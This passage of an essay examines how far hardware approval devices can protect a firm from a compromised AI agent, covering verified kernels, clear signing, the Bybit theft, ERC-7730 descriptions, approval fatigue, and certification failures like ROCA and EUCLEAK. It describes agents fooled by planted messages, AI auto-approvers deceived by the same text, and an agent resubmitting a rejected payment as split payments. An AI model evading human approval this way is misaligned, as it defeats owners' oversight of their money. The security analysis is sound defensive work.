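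Huang eventually noticed the mistake because a Rust tool warned him that the program stored one of the numbers and never used it. He then fixed the code in a couple of hours. He doesn't say that an attacker could have exploited the mistake, but it affected a part of the system that every approval depends on. The program was only 5,000 lines long and was written by someone who had set out to understand every line of code in the device.

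### A kernel with a proof

The best evidence on how many mistakes a small kernel can contain comes from seL4, a microkernel that researchers in Australia developed in the 2000s. When they published their results in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, roughly the length Foundation gives for the KeyOS kernel. Testing and ordinary use had turned up 16 bugs, and the researchers then found 144 more while trying to prove mathematically that the C code was correct.

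The proof starts from a precise model of what the kernel should do in response to every request, and shows that everything the C code does conforms to that model. It covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. It rules out crashes and memory errors as well as wrong results. A program called a proof checker verified each step, so readers don't have to follow the argument themselves.

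*Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?* (Heiser, 2025) summarizes two later sets of proofs that extended the result. One shows that the compiled program matches the C code, which protects against a faulty or malicious compiler. The other shows that a process can't read or change data without the right capability and can't stop other processes from using their own resources. With such a kernel, a malicious game on an approval device couldn't change the account number in the display service's memory, provided the device's maker had assigned the capabilities correctly.

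Writing the kernel took about two person-years. The original proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent on new tools. *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* (Sison, 2024) reports that the proof for the C code applies to the x86 processors used in most PCs, but the later proofs about the compiled program and security don't.

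The researchers also assumed, without proof, that the processor worked as its manual described and that the boot code and hand-written assembly code were correct. The assumption about processors failed in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel chips that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4's C code still matched its model, but the developers had to add a protection for the affected chips. A hardware trojan like A2, which gives an attacker's program the operating system's privileges, would defeat a proved kernel in the same way.

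Huang and Cross considered using seL4 but wrote Xous instead, partly because they wanted to understand every line. That is a good reason for a designer, but an owner who will never read either kernel has better evidence for trusting seL4. Even a perfect kernel, though, would deliver a wrong account number if the display service sent one. *Modular, Full-System Verification*, by Malecha, Dang and colleagues, presents a way to describe an operating system so that people can also prove properties of the programs running on it.

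### Proving a signing device down to its circuits

A device that only signs is much simpler than one with a touchscreen and applications, so researchers have been able to prove more about it. In *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) introduced Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are devices that guard keys and perform a few fixed operations with them. Developers can use Knox to prove that a module's software and circuits together meet a short specification, and that its timing reveals nothing beyond what the specification allows.

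Suppose a device checks a PIN one digit at a time and rejects it at the first wrong digit. The device accepts only the correct PIN, so an ordinary proof of correctness would succeed. But a thief who measures the response time can learn how many digits were right before the rejection and work out the PIN digit by digit.

Knox's definition, information-preserving refinement, rules this out. It compares the real device with an imaginary emulator that has no access to the PIN and receives only what the specification permits, here "accepted" or "rejected". The emulator must reproduce the signals on the device's wires in every clock cycle. If it can, the signals contain no information beyond the permitted answer. It can't do this for the leaky PIN check, because the timing of the answer depends on how many digits were right, and the emulator doesn't receive that number.

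One of the devices the team verified with Knox generates six-digit login codes. It has about 3,000 lines of circuit code and 360 lines of software. Its specification is about ten lines long, apart from the standard formula for the codes.

Parfait, which followed in 2024, can handle larger devices. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues divided the proof into levels between the specification and the circuit. They proved that each level leaks no more than the one above it, so the bottom level leaks no more than the specification allows. Dividing the proof this way let them use a different method at each level and reuse existing work, including the verified compiler CompCert. One of their devices signs certificates with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. It has about 2,300 lines of software, 13,500 lines of circuit code and a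 40-line specification.

A reviewer can read 40 lines in a few minutes and run the proof checker to confirm that the other 15,800 conform to them. An approval device could keep its key in such a component and leave the larger operating system outside it. The component would still need a trustworthy way to detect what the bookkeeper saw and whether she pressed the button, and the specification would have to include that.

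The proofs cover digital signals at each clock cycle, but not power consumption, which can also reveal a key, or a thief who disturbs the chip with a laser. They apply to the design, not the finished chip, so they wouldn't rule out swapped cells like those Dorschel's team used against Ibex, the processor that the certificate-signing device also uses.

Knox's original definition also did not cover randomness, which a device needs to create its own keys. Zhao (2024) extended it to modules with random number generators. A specification requiring recovery phrases to come from the hardware generator could have exposed Coldcard's mistake, but someone would have had to think of including that requirement.

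Software with a correctness proof can still have bugs in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested several C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in all of them, including CompCert, which its developers had partly proved correct. They found no bugs in the proved part of CompCert, though the other compilers had bugs in the corresponding part.

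### Proofs written by AI

People wrote the seL4 proof mostly by hand, which took twenty person-years. A similar proof would probably take less work in late 2026, because AI models have since become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A security review by an AI model does require that trust, since the model can overlook a flaw and still report that the code is sound.

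The savings could be greatest after the first release, because any change to the code can invalidate part of a proof. Huang wrote in 2022 that Xous had to move to a new version of Rust every six weeks. A company as small as Foundation could hardly pay specialists to repair a proof that often, but it might be able to have an AI model do it overnight.

People would still have to decide what to prove. A specification might require the device to sign only after a button press, but not require the account number on the screen to match the one in the signed message. A device that showed the supplier's number but signed a payment to a thief could satisfy that specification, and the proof checker would accept the proof.

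## Applications, and what the person is shown before approving

An application on the approval device usually turns the agent's request into the words on the screen. If it gets the words wrong, a bookkeeper can approve a payment to a thief even if the device's chip is genuine and its kernel is faultless. So how much a reviewer has to read also depends on who may write applications for the device and what those applications can do.

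### Three ways to run applications

Trezor builds the code for every currency into one firmware. Sourcify, a service that checks published code on the Ethereum blockchain, links to the code for Ethereum payments in its *Introduction to ERC-7730*. That code is in the same public repository as the rest. Trezor decides what the firmware includes, and outsiders can read all of it and rebuild it as a whole. The device loads no separate applications, so no application can show a false approval screen. But the code for one currency may be able to access the keys for another. Ledger, which sells the alternative, argues that a fault in one currency's code can affect all the others in such a design. A firm that wanted its Trezor to approve code releases would have to persuade Trezor to add the feature, or write and run its own firmware.

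Ledger's devices run a separate application for each currency. The device computes every private key from the recovery phrase and a "path", a series of numbers that works like a folder name. Each application may use only its own path. *Threat Model*, by Ledger's security research team, Ledger Donjon, gives the example of the Zcoin application, which cannot compute Dogecoin keys.

The separation has had gaps. Some Bitcoin owners kept money on unusual paths, which applications for currencies descended from Bitcoin could also request. According to Ledger Donjon's *Ledger Security Bulletin 014*, blocking those requests would have left some owners unable to spend their money, so Ledger had the device display a warning instead. Ledger later enforced the paths strictly and released a recovery application that can still reach any key, which Ledger Donjon advises people to use only when they have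 to.

Before Ledger lists an outside developer's application, the developer must hire one of Ledger's partner firms to audit it, and Ledger reads the report. Ledger's *Security audit* requires the auditors to check that every signature needs the owner's approval and that the owner can see the amount and the destination. They must also look for ways the screens could mislead the owner, and have an AI model review the code as well as reading it themselves. These requirements are demanding and public, but the developer pays the auditor and Ledger decides which auditors qualify.

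Ledger's devices will also run applications that nobody has audited, since anyone can load their own. A malicious payment application could display a supplier's account number while signing a payment to a thief's, because it supplies the text for its own approval screen. A malicious game could draw the same screen but couldn't sign the payment, because it has no access to the payment keys. It could still display a convincing request for the recovery phrase.

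Foundation's KeyOS is a platform for outside developers. Foundation's *Build apps for KeyOS* describes applications as complete programs with their own interface, storage and declared permissions. In May 2026 Foundation planned to open an application store by the end of June, and it named Cake Wallet as the first outside team to release an application. There is still no catalog, and owners have to judge outside applications for themselves. (Developers can submit their work for a showcase, with a link to the code and some screenshots, but that is hardly a security review.)

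Outsiders can read the code of Foundation's built-in applications, but for other applications they may have only the manifest. The manifest shows whether an application can request signatures, but not whether it will accurately describe what is being signed. An application that draws its own interface could also imitate the device's approval screen. Foundation writes that the operating system has to "prevent spoofed approvals", but doesn't explain how the bookkeeper would recognize a real approval screen. One solution would be a strip of the screen that applications can never draw on.

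For the firm with the $4,800 invoice, a single open firmware is probably the easiest to trust, if it already supports the action the firm wants to approve. The other two models are more useful for AI agents, whose requests are too varied for any maker to write an application for each.

### What is shown must be what is signed

Device makers often promise that "what you see is what you sign". To keep that promise, the device must generate the text on its screen from the same bytes it signs, and the person must be able to learn from that text every important effect of her approval.

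A device can fully meet the first requirement and fail the second by displaying the raw bytes. Approving an action from such a screen is called blind signing. In clear signing, the device displays the action in readable terms that it derives from the data it will sign. If those terms leave out a field, two payments that differ only in that field look the same. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), the problem arose because engineers designed wallet signatures for computers to verify rather than for people to interpret.

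Suppose the supplier accepts USDT, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, records who owns how many tokens. To pay the supplier, the firm sends this contract 68 bytes of data. The first four, written a9059cbb, identify the function that transfers tokens. The next 32 hold the recipient's address, and the last 32 hold the amount in millionths of a token, here 4,800,000,000. The device has to turn these bytes into a sentence, and the payment can go wrong at every step.

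| Step | What the device does | How the payment can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Takes the contract's address and the 68 bytes from the laptop | Malware has already put in the thief's address |
| Look up | Finds a description of this contract | No description exists, or an attacker wrote it |
| Decode | Recognizes a transfer and splits the rest into an address and a number | A different contract has a function with the same name that does something else |
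| Format | Divides by a million, adds "USDT" and may replace the address with a name | With the wrong divisor, the screen shows 4.8 USDT; a corrupted directory gives the thief's address the supplier's name |
| Display | Shows "Send 4,800 USDT" and the recipient | A very long name pushes the address off the screen |
| Sign | Signs the data it received | Faulty or malicious firmware signs something else |

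Someone who reads the device's code can find mistakes in how it decodes, formats, displays and signs. But the code doesn't contain the contract's description or the directory of names, which usually come from outside the device. Even faultless code can't correct an address that malware changed on the laptop.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without breaking into any of its signing devices. The money was in a wallet made by Safe. The wallet is a smart contract that releases funds only when enough people have signed, which for Bybit meant at least three. Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer out of the wallet through Safe's website.

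The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to alter a program on the website. A report by the security firm Verichains, quoted in The Daily Hodl (2025), dates the change to 19 February at 15:29 UTC. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarizes an interim report by Sygnia, another firm, which Bybit hired. The altered program acted only on payments from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put clean files back. Sygnia found the altered program on the computers of all the signers involved, but no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's systems.

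*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the program did. When a Bybit employee began to sign, the program saved a copy of the intended transfer, replaced the destination, data and amount, and changed the "operation" field from 0 to 1. After the employee signed this altered message, the program put the original details back on the page and kept the signature.

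Operation 0 makes the wallet call another contract, for example to send it money, while operation 1 makes the wallet run the other contract's code as if it were its own. The attackers' contract had a function named "transfer", so the data began with a9059cbb, like an ordinary token payment. The function overwrote the address Bybit's wallet stored for its own program, without moving any tokens. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' program. They used it to take 401,346 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 113,375 units of three tokens tied to ether, according to CertiK, a blockchain security company.

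CertiK also relayed the account of Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last. He had checked the web address, and the page showed the correct destination, but his Ledger received different data. He said he didn't check the details on the Ledger before he signed.

Even if he had checked what the device displayed, he might not have understood it. Rivas and colleagues had to infer what the signers' devices showed, so they sent the same kind of message to a Trezor Model T. The screen showed the message's fields, but the most important one contained unreadable code. The clearest warning was a 1 where an ordinary transfer has a 0, and even the 1 could have looked normal because Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of the same type in January. A device that couldn't interpret this kind of message would have required blind signing.

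An inspectable device would not have prevented the theft, because the devices worked as designed and produced valid signatures for the data they received. A reviewer could have read all of the Model T's open firmware and found nothing wrong, and the owner would still have seen the unreadable code. Reading Safe's published code wouldn't have helped either, since the attackers changed only the copy on the web server.

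Rivas and colleagues suggest remedies that have little to do with openness. Bybit needed only to transfer money, so it could have used a simpler contract without operation 1, whose messages a device could display in plain words. It could also have had a separate service check each signed transaction against fixed rules before it took effect. The contract would have had to require the service's approval, because the attackers submitted the final transaction themselves.

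### Files that describe a contract

An open format called ERC-7730 is meant to provide the plain-language descriptions that Bybit's signers lacked. Ledger began the work, and *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), which is still officially a draft, sets out the format. For each smart contract, somebody writes a short file with three main parts: the addresses where the contract runs, fixed facts such as the owner's name, and instructions for displaying each function. In the file for USDT, the entry for "transfer" has the heading "Send" and labels its two values "Amount" and "To".

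A device may apply a file only to the addresses listed in it. That rule matters in a case like Bybit's because anyone can copy a function's four identifying bytes, which depend only on its name and the types of its inputs. A device that followed the rule could not have used the USDT file to describe the attackers' contract, which had a different address. It should instead have shown something like "Unknown function". The attackers had created the contract only three days before the theft, so it probably had no trustworthy description. A signer who doesn't look at the device won't see the warning, however. Castillo and colleagues also expect that small devices will at first have restrictions on handling one instruction nested inside another, as in Bybit's message.

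Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* describes the weaknesses of two simpler methods. A wallet can simulate a payment and show the predicted result, but a legitimate transfer to another blockchain then looks like a total loss. It can also use the contract's own list of functions, but that list can be misleading if the contract is malicious.

The bookkeeper has to trust whoever wrote the description file. Castillo and colleagues expect the contract's developers to write it, since they know best what the contract does, but a developer could be a thief. Their list of possible attacks includes a worthless token that calls itself USDT and a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth", so that the screen appears to name a different recipient. An attacker could also slip false descriptions into the public collection where wallets get their files.

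That collection was on Ledger's account until 12 May 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, took it over. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that anyone can contribute a file, independent reviewers sign statements that it is accurate, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Sourcify stresses that a file's presence in the collection doesn't mean the file is safe. The security firm Cyfrin has published the first round of reviews.

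The files are easy to inspect because they are short and public, and a reviewer can compare each one with the contract's code. But the wallet's maker chooses the reviewers for the bookkeeper, so two devices may describe the same payment differently, and she should be able to find out which reviewers her device relies on. A Ledger device displays a payment from another company's wallet software in clear terms only if that company has an agreement with Ledger.

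In *EIP-7730*, the public discussion of the proposal, one critic called central collections of descriptions "honeypots" that attackers could use to deceive people on a massive scale. *ERC-8283*, a proposal still in development, would keep the collection on the blockchain. That would make it harder for any one organization to control, but the descriptions could still be false.

Another participant in the discussion noted that if hackers take over a contract and its reviewers revoke their approval, a wallet treats it like any contract without a description. People often approve those blindly, and probably will for years, so the participant proposed a separate warning for contracts known to be dangerous. A third participant described a contract that makes a batch of payments, some with the user's money and some with its own. A file that lists every payment overstates what the user will spend,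 and a file that shows only the first may hide most of it. This participant had found no way to show only the payments that the user funds.

### Deploying code and sharing passwords

The bookkeeper's agent might also ask to publish a new version of the firm's website, or to give an outside accountant a password. No equivalent of ERC-7730 covers such requests. Foundation argues that "Allow API call" is a useless prompt and that the screen should show the consequence, such as "deploy this commit to this environment".

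This is a clear improvement, but it meets only one of the two requirements for clear signing. Git identifies a commit by a hash, so signing the hash approves exactly one version of the code. The service that publishes the website can check the signature against the version it is about to install. But the bookkeeper sees 40 characters that mean nothing to her, and the consequences depend on code she hasn't read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives a smaller example. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

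The device could also display the project's name, the number of changed files and the name of a programmer who had reviewed and signed that version. The bookkeeper would then rely on the programmer's judgment, which is more sensible than having to judge the code herself. The device would have to check the programmer's signature itself, because an agent could write "reviewed by Anna" in its request.

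A request to share a password, such as "Share the bank login with Smith Accounting", is easy to understand, but the device can't control what Smith Accounting does with the login afterwards. It would be better to request temporary, view-only access to statements, if the bank offers it. The device would also need a reliable way to connect the name "Smith Accounting" to a particular recipient, as it does with names for payment addresses.

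Some consequences can't be seen in a single request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in general. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder and, an hour later, to make the folder public. Each request could be harmless alone, and a device that accurately described them one at a time would give the bookkeeper no reason to object.

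Ledger's agent tools mostly avoid these problems by concentrating on payments. One of Ledger's examples for Agent Intent, its queue of proposals from agents, is an instruction to move 20% of the owner's dollar tokens into ether if ether falls by 10% in a day. The device can display the resulting exchange accurately, but the fall in price is not part of the transaction. If a planted message convinced the agent that the price had crashed when it hadn't, the device would display the same exchange.

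For other kinds of work, the owner can use a Ledger device to encrypt an agent's secrets or to log in to services such as GitHub, where many firms keep their code. In both cases, the device doesn't show the owner what the agent does next. A Ledger sales page describes the plan for agent proposals and rules as "Crypto first, then beyond".

Foundation's plans are broader and less specific. In its account of KeyOS, an agent would have to request one particular code merge, listing the checks it had passed and its ticket, instead of receiving general access to GitHub. The operating system would carry this request as a structured message and turn it into a standard text for approval. But Foundation has not published a common format for these texts, and it leaves approval applications to outside developers. Each developer therefore decides which fields to show and how to word them, and a reviewer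 has to examine those decisions separately for every application.

A shared format would reduce that work. GitHub could publish a description of its own requests, outside reviewers could sign it, and every device could use it. The services would also have to refuse requests that lack a matching signature, which they have less reason to do than a blockchain built around signatures.

### Too many requests

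Clear wording doesn't help if the bookkeeper has stopped reading the screens. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarizes earlier research in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar. A third line of research found that the effect of warnings depends strongly on their design, so better screens should help somewhat.

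*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. In 105 of them, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and a few cases involved both problems. Because the figures cover only cases that people reported, they don't measure how often approvals fail. They do suggest that switching prompts off is a more common problem than prompts that give too little information.

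In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work in software described clicking through familiar prompts and growing less careful over time. The study warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since they may only reflect habit or a deadline. It also notes that an agent looks for another route when someone refuses a request. So after the bookkeeper rejects the $4,800 payment, her agent might propose it again as, for example, two payments of $2,400, and she may be less alert the second time.

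Nobody seems to have measured whether a separate device slows this decline in attention. Picking up a device takes more effort than clicking a box, which may make people pay attention at first. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which concerns people at a computer, leaves for future studies the hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It would be optimistic to assume that a device costing several hundred dollars will get people to read the hundredth screen of the day carefully.

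The obvious remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It also recommends making mistakes reversible, so people don't have to catch every one beforehand. Foundation also wants small requests to go through without a button press.

Many existing agents handle this poorly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the alternative to constant prompts is often an AI model that approves actions for the user, who may have little or no control over it. The same planted text that fooled the agent can also fool this model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automatic reviewers approved some actions that exceeded the user's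 instructions. Fixed rules are more predictable, but a rule that was sensible when it was written may not suit a later request.

If the device signs some payments without a button press, the code that applies the payment rules can spend the firm's money. That code needs as careful a review as the signing code, and it can't safely run on the laptop. Ledger describes a better arrangement in its product for companies, in which a person sets the rules with a Ledger device and a separate hardware security module enforces them. To know what that module will approve, people have to be able to examine its program as well as the device's.

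The rules also need checking, because they can fail even when the code is perfect. Suppose the firm lets its agent make payments of up to $100 without asking. A thief who controls the agent can take the $4,800 in 48 payments, and the bookkeeper will never see an approval screen. A daily limit of $300 would stretch the theft over 16 days, and a list of approved account numbers would prevent it, as long as adding a new number always requires a button press. To enforce the daily limit, the device must keep a running total that neither the laptop nor a restart can reset.

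Outsiders should be able to inspect the program that applies the firm's limits, but the firm doesn't have to publish the limits themselves, since that would only tell thieves how much they could take unnoticed. The bookkeeper and the firm's accountant need to be able to read the current rules on the device's own screen, along with a record of every payment the device approved without asking.

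## What certificates and outside tests reveal about closed devices

If the maker doesn't publish the program that applies the firm's payment limits, outsiders can't read it, so the bookkeeper with the $4,800 invoice needs other evidence that the device is sound. She will probably find a label on the maker's website, such as "EAL6+", which refers to an evaluation under Common Criteria.

### How a laboratory evaluates a product

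The maker starts by writing a security target, a document that defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, which security functions they must perform and what the maker assumes about the people and equipment around them. Makers of common products, such as smart cards, usually base theirs on a template called a protection profile.

The maker then assembles evidence that the product meets the target and gives the evidence and the target to a private testing laboratory. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the laboratory compares the evidence with the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate.

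*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole certification system, reports that an evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The maker pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to pass products that should fail. The certification body's oversight limits this, and a laboratory caught approving bad products would risk its accreditation. But a maker can choose among laboratories and presumably prefers one that raises few objections.

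The public can read the certificate, the security target and a report summarizing the results. The design documents stay secret, and the laboratory's procedures, tools and detailed findings usually do too. Nobody else can repeat the evaluation, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually does the re-evaluations.

### What an assurance level grades

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), treats each level as a predefined package of requirements. Higher levels require the maker to supply more detailed evidence and the laboratory to examine it more thoroughly. A plus sign after a level means the maker added requirements beyond the package. Vulnerability testing has its own scale from 1 to 5, and the best secure elements reach 5.

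EAL6 means that a laboratory examined the product more closely than it would have at EAL4, not that the product has fewer flaws. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, quotes the standard's description of an evaluation's result as "a level of confidence" in the product's security functions. Even the levels that require a mathematical proof about the specification don't require a proof that the finished code conforms to it, such as the one the seL4 researchers produced for their kernel.

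A certificate also provides little assurance if its security target assumes that the likely attacks won't happen. Janovsky and colleagues cite a version of Windows certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. In the report for a certified network camera, they also found the statement that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where most people would expect an attack.

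A secure element's certificate covers the chip and the software libraries listed in it. It doesn't cover firmware that another company adds later, unless that company pays for an evaluation of the combination. An approval device could contain an EAL6+ chip and still display the wrong account number, because the code that draws the screen wasn't part of the chip's evaluation.

Even a further evaluation can miss a mistake in how the firmware uses the chip. The Athena IDProtect, a certified smart card, used a certified Atmel library with two sets of signing functions, one fast and one secure. Only the secure set protected against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. Researchers later found they could recover the card's keys from slight differences in signing time, and concluded that the card's developers had probably chosen the fast functions by mistake.

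### ROCA

In 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic, Britain and Italy showed that they could compute private keys made by certified chips from Infineon, a large German chipmaker. The attack, which they called ROCA, affected keys for RSA, an older signature scheme whose public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes from *N* can compute the private key.

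To create a key, a chip tries one random candidate after another until it finds a prime, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out, every prime it produced had this form:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. Only *k* and *a* vary from one prime to the next. The formula guarantees that no small prime divides *p*, so the chip spends less time testing numbers that aren't prime. But it also leaves far fewer primes to choose from. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* has only 37 bits and *a* only 62, so the prime contains 99 bits of randomness.

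An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder of *p* after division by *M*. If that remainder supplies at least half of the bits of *p*, a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can find the rest. There were too many values of *a* to try with *M* itself, but *M* was so large that the remainder supplied much more information than Coppersmith's method needs. Nemec and colleagues could therefore replace *M* with a smaller number that divides it, which reduced the guesses to a practical number.

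*ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of the Czech research center CRoCS, put the cost of renting computers for the attack at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, the most common length at the time. The attacker could do this with only the public key, without touching the device. A thief wouldn't spend $40,000 to divert one $4,800 payment, but the stolen key would also work for every later payment.

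According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the company began using Fast Prime around 2010, and BSI certified the library that contained it. Nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification. The researchers traced the flaw to 2012 or earlier, so it lasted at least five years. Janovsky and colleagues' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

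Some commentators defended the evaluators. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, argued that a laboratory checks whether a maker has implemented a function securely, and that it never evaluated the security of the function itself. Ansper (2017) made a similar point on a slide headed "Certified is not Secure", adding that nobody knew of any weakness in such shortcuts at the time. This may be a fair defense of the laboratory, but it means the certificate is less useful to an owner, who wants to know whether anybody can compute her key.

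The researchers who found the flaw had neither the library's source code nor its compiled code, which the chip keeps in protected memory. They generated a large number of keys on Infineon's cards, exported them and divided them by small primes. The remainders were unevenly distributed, and the team reconstructed the formula from the pattern. A specialist who examined the source code could have seen the formula directly. Joye and Paillier had already published a similar method that picks a random number where Infineon always used 65537, and their version doesn't have the flaw.

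### What happened to the cards

CRoCS confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Computer makers could update the security chips in their laptops, but many smart cards stored the faulty code in memory that nobody can change.

Estonia was badly exposed because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. On 3 November 2017 it suspended the electronic functions of 760,000 cards. Owners could restore them from any computer with a card reader, because the cards also contained other cryptographic software. By the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw.

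The official warnings had not worked. An Austrian notice reached all EU governments in June 2017, but Janovsky and colleagues found that it named a company that builds products on Infineon's chips instead of Infineon itself. Estonia's cards contained a different chip with the same faulty library, so the notice didn't alert the Estonian government, which learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Information System Authority concluded that both the vendors and the international warning systems had failed it, and that it had been able to act because of information from the researchers.

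Owners can learn of a flaw in a closed security chip without signing a secrecy agreement, though Foundation once complained that they never would. The ROCA team published everything except its attack code. But even Estonia's government, which depended on the chips, had trouble finding out whether it was affected.

A buyer may not be able to judge a device by its certificate's title either. Seven years after ROCA, a BSI (2024) report on an Infineon chip still listed version 1.02.013 of the RSA library as one of three options. Nemec and colleagues had identified that version as the one in which the flaw probably began. A careful buyer would have to ask which version her device contains and what conditions the report places on using that version.

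### EUCLEAK

The flaw that Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described lasted much longer. Thomas Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, found it in Infineon's software for ECDSA, the signature scheme used by most login keys and many cryptocurrency wallets. For every signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h* is the message's digest, *d* is the private key, *n* is a public constant and *r* is a number derived from *k*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Rearranging the equation gives

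*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*

Everything on the right except *k* is public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key.

The chip has to calculate *k*⁻¹, the inverse of *k*. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which performs a series of divisions. How many divisions there are and how long each takes depend on the number being inverted, so their timing can reveal that number. Infineon's programmers had anticipated this and made the chip multiply *k* by a random number, called a mask, before inverting the result. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so it had only about four billion possible values. An attacker can recover the masked number from the timing and then try the possible masks.

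Roche couldn't read the code, and a login key doesn't let anyone choose or see its private keys. So he bought a Feitian smart card with a similar Infineon chip, which let him load keys he already knew. He held a small probe over the card to record the chip's electromagnetic signals, and worked out what each stretch of signal meant. After about two years of work, with long breaks, he could extract a key from the card, and two weeks later he could do the same with a YubiKey 5Ci. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. An attacker would have to open the YubiKey's case and record its signals for a few minutes. The calculation afterward took Roche a day, though he expected more work could cut it to under an hour.

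The vulnerable code had been in use for 14 years and had passed about 80 evaluations, all at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. NinjaLab's results also have the advantage that others can try to repeat them. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group set out to do so in late 2024 after a request.

Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and YubiKeys sold with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from the attack. Owners can't update earlier ones. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a vulnerability record, also lists as affected older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a module that companies use to protect their keys. Infineon fixed its library by using a longer mask, but most chips already in use can't receive the fix.

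Infineon offered to send Roche a chip with the new library to test. He declined because he thought it would be very hard to confirm the change without the source code, and left the check to the licensed laboratories, which see the source during an evaluation. Owners therefore had to rely again on the kind of laboratory that had missed the flaw about 80 times.

### How certified products have fared

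ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because they were very serious, so a buyer can't infer from them how often certified products fail. Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database.

They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of the products, or about 7%. Of these vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer, were similar to those in open-source software. The 7% is a minimum, because the software missed some matches and the database omits some flaws.

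The database has especially poor coverage of certified smart cards, the products that matter most to an approval device. It contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, one of which was ROCA. The researchers explain that the smart card industry doesn't use the database as its main place to report flaws, and they left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis.

For other products, they asked whether stricter evaluation went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning almost no relationship. The correlation was −0.02 between the assurance level and the number of vulnerabilities, and −0.28 between the level and their average severity. Six of the individual requirements, including independent testing and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity of −0.24 to −0.35.

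This is modest evidence in favor of certificates. Thorough evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws, although makers who pay for it may be more careful to begin with. The results don't give buyers a reason to expect fewer flaws in a device certified at a higher level.

The researchers also read 25 updates to certified products with known vulnerabilities. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and came with instructions to keep it switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons in a document the public can't read.

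One flawed chip can affect many products. *Chain of trust* (2024) found that more than 10% of all certified products rely on the security functions of about a dozen chips. A firm that required signatures from two devices by different makers would gain less protection than it expected if both contained the same chip.

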